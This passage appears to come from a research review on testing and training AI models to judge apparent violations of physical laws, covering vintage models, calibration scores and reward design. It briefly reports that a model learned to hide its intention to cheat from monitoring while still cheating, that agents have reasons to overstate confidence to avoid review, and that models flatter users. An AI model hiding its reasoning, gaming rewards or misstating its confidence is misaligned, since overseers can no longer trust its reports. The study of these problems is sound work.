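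This method could imitate a real discovery, in which correct data contradict an accepted theory. Suppose a developer trains a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so an inverse-cube law would give it a year of 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years, but astronomers measure 11.9. A model that commits the conformist failure will look for a reason to dismiss the measurement. A better one will report the conflict, check the data and eventually doubt the law.

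But a model that rejects the implanted law may just be reproducing the real one from its training data. That data contained the inverse-square law many thousands of times, and Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs of this kind are brittle. A false rule about the conductivity of an invented family of compounds would be a cleaner test, because the training data would contain no true version. However, such a rule has little support from the rest of physics, so we would learn less from the test about how the model treats a conservation law.

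### Vintage models and the 1911 test

A *vintage model* is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, so it should not know how later scientific disputes ended. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If no later text had leaked into its training data, a model that succeeded could not have copied the answer.

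The vintage models released so far are too weak for this kind of test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents the smaller TypewriterLM and compares it with Talkie-1930 and GPT-1900, which has a training cutoff of 1900. The models were given difficult school science questions and questions about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff.

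| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | School science questions correct | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The science scores are for the models before chat training, and the event scores are for versions that can answer questions. The science test is multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report trying the 1911 test, and a model that scores barely above chance on school science could not realistically derive Einstein's equations.

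Old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as effective as training on versions typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Better transcription software uses modern AI systems, which sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

The last column of the table measures leakage but probably understates it, because a model that recalls only a fifth of the events it should may also fail to recall most of what has leaked. Talkie-1930 has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and TypewriterLM had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to library records that date a whole series by its first volume, which let later volumes through the filter. A physics journal founded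 in 1850 could bring in a 1920 article about relativity in the same way, and that one article would be enough to invalidate the test.

Leakage can also come from further training. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a version built to avoid the later data in GPT-1900's standard training set, with extra training on pre-1900 physics texts. Another card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a version trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on a task called "contradiction". If developers choose the contradictions or reward the answers knowing how physicists resolved them, they can pass on the solution without using any modern documents. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to help train Talkie-1930 as a chatbot, and acknowledge that this inevitably gives it some modern habits.

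A model trained only on English text would also lack much of what Einstein had. He published his early papers on relativity in German, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita set out in French the mathematics he needed. If such a model failed, the cause could therefore be the lack of these texts as much as a lack of ability.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that models would fail for a deeper reason, which is that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. The main example is general relativity, because Einstein had very little data showing that a new theory was needed. LongChang counts against a sweeping version of this claim, since GPT-6-Astra invented and tested explanations for effects that nobody had pointed out. But it could make as many observations as it wanted in the room, so its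 success there is little evidence about cases like Einstein's.

The 1911 test is also harder than it needs to be for testing how a model treats a conflict. A physicist in 1911 could have handled the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well without inventing a new theory of gravity. Beta decay would be a good case for a stronger model with Talkie's cutoff. By the end of 1930, experiments had shown that energy seemed to disappear in beta decay, but Wolfgang Pauli had suggested the neutrino only in a private letter. Richard Cox's 1928 hint of parity violation was also in print. A tester could describe both results and see whether the model dismissed either one or declared a law false.

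Asking a modern model to answer as if it were 1911 is much easier, but a poor substitute. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930, using 866 questions based on texts from the time. Talkie did best among the models scored by the probability they assigned to authentic answers, while commercial models were better at writing free-form answers. No model was fully convincing. Even a modern model that imitated the period perfectly would still have learned how Mercury's anomaly was resolved.

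### Fabricated phenomena

Tests can also ask AI systems to explain made-up observations, as Abram (2026) proposes in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*. The idea was inspired by past false alarms, such as the faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011 and LK-99, a material announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. Theorists offered plausible explanations for both before other scientists showed that the claims were wrong. A model cannot look up the explanation of something nobody has observed, so Abram suggests that a self-consistent answer would be evidence of original reasoning.

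The main danger, which Abram recognises, is that the test may reward coherent-sounding nonsense that only an expert would catch. A second model grading the explanations may make the same mistakes as the first. If the score depended only on the explanation, the proposal would also directly reward the crank failure. ChatGPT's answers to Jacob Irwin about faster-than-light travel might have scored well on such a test, because they included a reply to every objection.

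The test is more useful if the model must also state how likely the effect is to be real and which measurement would show whether it is. Suppose the prompt describes neutrinos that arrive 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would. A good answer might explain how a failure of relativity could produce this, put the probability far below 1%, and suggest timing the same beam with an independent clock. Graders should mark the explanation down if it conflicts with other measurements, such as those from the supernova of 1987, or if the model presents it as established.

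Abram advises choosing effects that are surprising but not impossible. That is sensible for a test of creativity, but a test of judgement needs effects across the whole range of plausibility, from an odd conductivity in a new compound to a machine that creates energy. A model that gives them all the same probability fails to account for how well physicists have tested each law.

### A worked test design

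A practical test could combine historical cases, derivations and simulated worlds in which half of the effects are real and half are spurious. The tester should tell the model this proportion, because otherwise a model that correctly assumes most apparent violations are errors would lose marks for that assumption.

The tester pairs historical cases that looked similar at the time. One pair could be the missing solar neutrinos and the faster-than-light neutrinos, only the first of which was a real anomaly. In both cases, a single experiment disagreed strongly with accepted theory. The tester removes names and dates, invents new particles and rescales the numbers. For example, 60 nanoseconds over 730 kilometres becomes 16 nanoseconds over 200 kilometres, which leaves the fractional difference in speed almost unchanged.

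The model may still recognise the case, so after it has answered, the tester asks whether the description resembles a known episode and sets aside any case the model identifies correctly. The tester can also write a second version in which the decisive evidence points the other way. For instance, the effect in the original parity experiment reversed with the magnetic field, but in the altered version it stays the same, which suggests a fault in the detector. A model that relies on memory will give the same answer to both versions.

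For the derivations, the tester takes correct calculations and plants an error in half of them. Abram points out that a flipped sign is too easy, because a model can find it by checking the algebra without understanding any physics. A better error is consistent throughout but physically wrong, such as using the formula for flat end caps on a sealed cavity with curved ones. The matching correct derivation could be for a cavity that emits 300 watts of microwaves through an opening, which does produce one micronewton of thrust. A model that answers "no thrust" to everything will get this case wrong.

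Abram notes that the prompt "this paper contains an error, find it" tells the model that there is something to find. Asking the model to review the paper for correctness is more realistic and much harder, because it has to decide whether to object at all. Published papers also contain mistakes of their own, so a person should check any objection to a step that the tester did not alter. Otherwise the tester would penalize a model for finding a real error.

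To measure honest reporting, the tester compares the final report with the log of the run to see whether the report mentions the conflict and whether it lists any checks the model never made. The tester can also run each case twice, once with a user who hopes for a discovery and once with a user who hopes the law will hold. If the model's stated probability that the law fails is 10% with the second user and 60% with the first, the difference measures how far the model shifts its answer to please the user.

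The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how good the stated probabilities are:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model gives that an effect is real, and o is 1 if it is real and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. This is how a careful model might do on six cases:

| Case | Real? | Stated probability | (p − o)² |
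|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised solar neutrinos | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 |
| Disguised faster-than-light neutrinos | No | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Thrust from a cavity with an opening | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Thrust from a sealed cavity, with a planted error | No | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Ball that accelerates by itself in an altered world | Yes | 80% | 0.0400 |
| Ball that seems to roll farther on a tile in an ordinary world | No | 30% | 0.0900 |

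The squares add up to 0.3029, so the Brier score is about 0.05. A model that always gives 1%, or always gives 99%, scores 0.49. A model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. It is calibrated, since half of the effects are real, but its answers don't help tell which ones are real. A test should therefore report the Brier score as well as calibration.

A model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. If it really believes that an effect has probability q but states p, its expected score is

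(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. This makes the Brier score safer than a score that counts only right answers, under which a model loses nothing by claiming certainty.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a sealed cavity produces no thrust, a model that assigned thrust a probability of one in a thousand and a model that assigned it one in a billion get scores that differ by only a millionth. The tester can tell them apart by asking whether they would order a $100,000 laboratory test. With the costs used earlier, the test is worthwhile if the probability of a real thrust is above one in 100,000, so only the first model should order it.

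Six cases illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge a model. If a model accepts none of 60 independent spurious effects, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. Historians could not supply that many good pairs, so most of the cases would have to be planted errors and simulated worlds, which a program can produce in large numbers. The historical cases would then serve mainly to check whether a model that does well on artificial conflicts also does well on real ones.

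## Training models to handle such conflicts

Developers can train a model on the same kinds of cases they use to test it, but they have to reward the right behaviour. No published experiment appears to have trained a capable language model on conflicts with physical law. The closest attempt is probably the version of GPT-1900 that learned from "contradictions", but GPT-1900 scores no better than chance on school science. The evidence therefore comes from related tasks, mostly mathematics and factual questions.

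### What ordinary training rewards

In the usual method, a model attempts a problem several times and a program compares each final answer with an answer key. A match earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model's best answer has probability p of matching the key, the expected rewards are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

writing "I don't know": 0

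The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by always answering, even if p is 1%. It also gets the same reward whether it presents the answer as certain or as a guess, so the reward does not discourage overconfidence.

Tests that count only correct answers have the same flaw. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer.

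Developers can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for a wrong answer. By the same threshold rule as for reports, answering then raises the expected score only if p is above L / (L + 1), or 99% for a penalty of 99 points. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adapt to it. When they tried this with penalties of 3 and 9 points on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing.

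A model should need much less confidence to mention a strange result than to claim a discovery, but training with a fixed penalty gives it only one confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train one model to follow different stated confidence targets and tests the method on ordinary question answering.

Penalties for wrong answers don't help when the model correctly disagrees with the answer key. If a developer had written a question about single-minus gluon amplitudes in 2025, the key would have given the textbook answer, zero. A model that derived the correct nonzero formula would have received no points, or lost L points, however sound its derivation, while a model that copied the textbook would have received 1 point.

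There is direct evidence that this kind of training makes models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers only. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its overconfidence grew even though it solved more problems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints a similar comparison for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but much less so afterwards.

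### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can ask the model to state its confidence q and subtract the Brier score as a penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true confidence (q = p). The first term grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. If p is 30%, the expected reward is −0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.09 for stating 30%.

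Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved this result and used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of evidence. On similar questions, the model's calibration error was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after ordinary training. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the error only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

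Penalizing miscalibration too heavily can make a model less accurate. If developers reward calibration alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell to almost zero under such a reward. Doubling the Brier penalty is also risky. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, the best expected reward for a genuine attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. In one experiment, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. An apparent violation of a physical law is a hard problem, so a model trained this way might give up on it.

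Models also have to stay calibrated on problems unlike those in training. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with several models and added their own reward, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points on unfamiliar tasks, including graduate-level science questions.

| Study and model | Training problems | Before training | Correct answers only | With Brier penalty | RL-ARC |
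|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Questions with evidence | 40 | 46 | 21 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 45 | 49 | 25 | – |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 49 | 50 | 20 | 16 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 34 | 48 | 22 | 17 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Mathematics | 44 | 53 | 28 | 19 |

The Brier penalty roughly halved the error in every row, but an error of 20 points is still large. A model could state 90% confidence and be right only 70% of the time. All these models are also far smaller than the ones physicists use.

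Studies differ on how much the penalty reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss when training on similar problems, but Lee and Lee's Llama model solved 52% of mathematics problems with the penalty and 59% without it. Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict during training, in which changes that make an overconfident model more accurate tend to make it less calibrated. They avoided the loss by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible model and not the training process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise notes that the reward provides the correct incentive but doesn't guarantee the result.

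*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces right-or-wrong labels with a target based on how much the model's own answers vary. This would let developers train on problems without an answer key, but it seems risky for physics. A model that makes the same mistake in every attempt would learn to be confident in it.

### Claims at one in a million

These rewards work much less well for very small probabilities, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between them. Stating one in a thousand instead of one in a million lowers the model's reward by about a millionth of a point, while luck alone changes the reward by a whole point on a problem the model has an even chance of solving. Training would therefore hardly ever correct such an error.

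The training set may not contain any real violations of physical laws. If one case in a million were real, a set of 20,000 would have a 98% chance of containing none. A model that always stated a probability of zero would then get a perfect Brier score, despite breaking Cromwell's rule. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that the score encourages forecasts of zero. For example, if something happens 10% of the time, a forecast of 0% gets a better average score than a forecast of 25%.

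Mixing rare and common cases doesn't solve the problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which half the questions are even bets and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even bets scores about 0.125, which is worse than the roughly 0.1 scored by one who is moderately good at the even bets but knows nothing about the rare events. Good calibration on common events doesn't guarantee good calibration on rare ones either, as *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows for forecasts of extreme events.

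A logarithmic penalty is more sensitive. When an event that the model gave probability q happens, the penalty is −ln(q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Stating one in a thousand instead of one in a million would lower the expected reward by about a thousandth of a point, a thousand times more than under the Brier penalty. But an unlimited penalty can also give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, which prevents this but means the model cannot state a probability below about 0.5%.

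A better approach is probably to train the model on more frequent events and have it calculate the rare ones. In the cavity example, the chances of a mistake, of its looking like a thrust and of its passing four independent checks multiply to

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1⁴ = one in a million

A set of 20,000 problems would contain about 2,000 mistakes, and about 200 of those would look like a thrust. That is enough to learn both rates, and developers can train the model on each check separately. The set should also include mistakes that several checks share, because otherwise the model would treat the checks as independent and multiply their probabilities. The prior for the law has to come from past experiments, because training problems can't show how often momentum conservation fails. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained this way gives sensible answers for probabilities near one in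 a million.

### Rewarding the reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation of zero thrust and to one in which the model changed a factor until the forces cancelled. *Process rewards* address this by scoring the steps as well. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one scoring model on human labels for individual steps in mathematics solutions, and another on final answers only. When choosing among many solutions to a problem, the model trained on step labels picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. This shows that step labels help select good solutions, but the experiment did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

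Lee and Lee's method only partly solves the problem because it doesn't check the reasoning itself. The model states its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer. If the answer is correct, the model loses points for any gap between the two figures, and if the answer is wrong, it loses points for having been confident in the reasoning. A model that fudged its reasoning to reach the correct answer of zero thrust would therefore earn the maximum reward by claiming 100% confidence in both.

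Scoring a model's written steps can also teach it to make those steps look better. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often continued to cheat. For physics, it would be safer to reward checks that appear in the log of the programs the model ran. The developer can plant errors that a proper check would expose, so the model can't earn the reward by running a check that always passes.

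### Matched real and spurious cases

Training a model to handle anomalies requires some examples where it is right to disagree with the expected answer. Damani and colleagues did something similar by removing evidence from their training questions. Each question needed two particular paragraphs to answer. They kept both paragraphs in a third of the training set, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest, so the model had to learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. Training on files like those in Zhang and Li's gene experiment, with the evidence removed or reversed, would be a natural next step.

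For physics, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes using scientific simulations to check a model's work during training. This is only a proposal so far. A simulation that follows accepted physics would have the same bias as the answer key, so some simulated worlds need altered laws. Developers know the true law in each world, so they can reward a model for correctly rejecting the familiar one.

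However, if half the training cases are real, the model may learn to start at even odds, as it would if it took its prior from famous cases. Developers could avoid this by varying the proportion of real cases and telling the model what the proportion is, so that it learns to use the prior it is given instead of memorising one.

### Flattery and written character

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so training on their approval rewards confidence as well as agreement. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes sycophancy as a form of miscalibration: the model is too confident that the user is right. If so, developers could train against it by including users' opinions in training problems and rewarding calibrated answers.

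Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tried a simple version of this training in 2023. They trained models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. Afterwards, the larger models were much less likely to accept an obviously false sum because the user believed it. The researchers used only claims that the model could already judge correctly, which would exclude most new theories of physics.

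Reducing flattery may not make a model much better at finding errors. OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5, but GPT-5 still accepted 29% of the false theorems in BrokenMath. Training should also include examples in which the user is right, so that the model doesn't learn to resist every objection.

Developers can also train a model on a written description of how it should behave. In 2024 OpenAI trained its o1 models to recall and apply written safety rules before answering, and reported that the models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic trains Claude with a long document about its character, including that it should have calibrated confidence. Developers could add to such a description that a model should report a conflict with a physical law without announcing it as a discovery. The published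 evidence concerns safety rules and general conduct, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow this instruction after three weeks of work on a derivation.

### Faulty answer keys and rewards for novelty

Training on a faulty answer key penalizes correct reasoning. In the Yale audit, faulty questions or reference answers explained more than half of the rejected answers. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can also affect a model's stated confidence. If a model is right 95% of the time and the key is wrong at random for 10% of questions, the model gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of about 86%, the chance that its answer matches the key. Predictable faults are worse, because if the key always repeats a textbook mistake, the model gets the highest reward by repeating it too, with high confidence. Developers can reduce this problem by having a physicist review questions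 on which a strong model keeps disagreeing with the key.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* notes that training a model to say "I don't know" more often may lead it to withhold things it does know. In physics, training a model to defer could similarly produce the conformist failure.

Rewarding novelty has the opposite risk. Suppose a developer adds a small bonus, b × q, for confidence q in a claimed discovery. With the Brier penalty, the model then earns most by stating

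q = p + b/2

where p is its true confidence. If b is 0.2, a model that is 60% sure will state 70%, which is a modest exaggeration. But a model that thinks a violation has a one in a million chance of being real will state about 10%, which exaggerates the probability a hundred thousand times. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a similar conflict between rewards for calibration and rewards for autonomy. If an agent may continue without human review only when it is confident, it has a reason to overstate its confidence. A developer who wants new ideas could reward a model for proposing them and for designing tests, but should pay for confidence only when it turns out to be justified.

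### How learning accepted physics can hide new physics

Some of the bias towards accepted physics may come from the training texts. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal with a five-fold symmetry that a theorem seemed to rule out. The theorem was correct, but it applies only to crystals whose pattern repeats regularly, and this one's did not. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the observation. They didn't test this, but they found that 12 leading models tended to propose similar hypotheses when given the same scientific question.

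In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect in cosmology. They first trained a small neural network on 22,000 simulated universes that followed the standard cosmological model, then trained it further on far fewer universes with additional physics, such as neutrinos with mass or a different law of gravity. The network had to work out each universe's properties from a summary of how its matter was distributed. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics*, according to The News International's *Scientists say AI can find new Physics faster but not without risks* (2026).

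The first stage often helped, and in the best cases the network needed only about a tenth as many of the more complicated simulations. But with one kind of summary that is especially sensitive to neutrino mass, the first stage made the network worse at measuring both that mass and σ₈, which describes how clumpy matter is. Massive neutrinos smooth out small clumps, and a lower σ₈ has a similar effect. The network learned in the first stage to attribute all such smoothing to σ₈, and then had to unlearn this. The problem was greatest when it had few examples of the new physics.

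Krishnaraj and colleagues got the best results when they gave the network, from the start, spare outputs that had no meaning until the second stage. When they froze what the network had learned about the standard model and trained only a new final part, the network often did worse than one that had never seen the standard model.

The network was tiny compared with a language model and learned from numbers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. It also had labelled examples of the new physics, which nobody has before a real discovery. But language models could well have the same problem, because a new physical effect is easy to miss if it looks like a change in something familiar. Developers who train models on altered worlds should therefore include effects that closely resemble ordinary physics, such as a weak new force that looks like friction.
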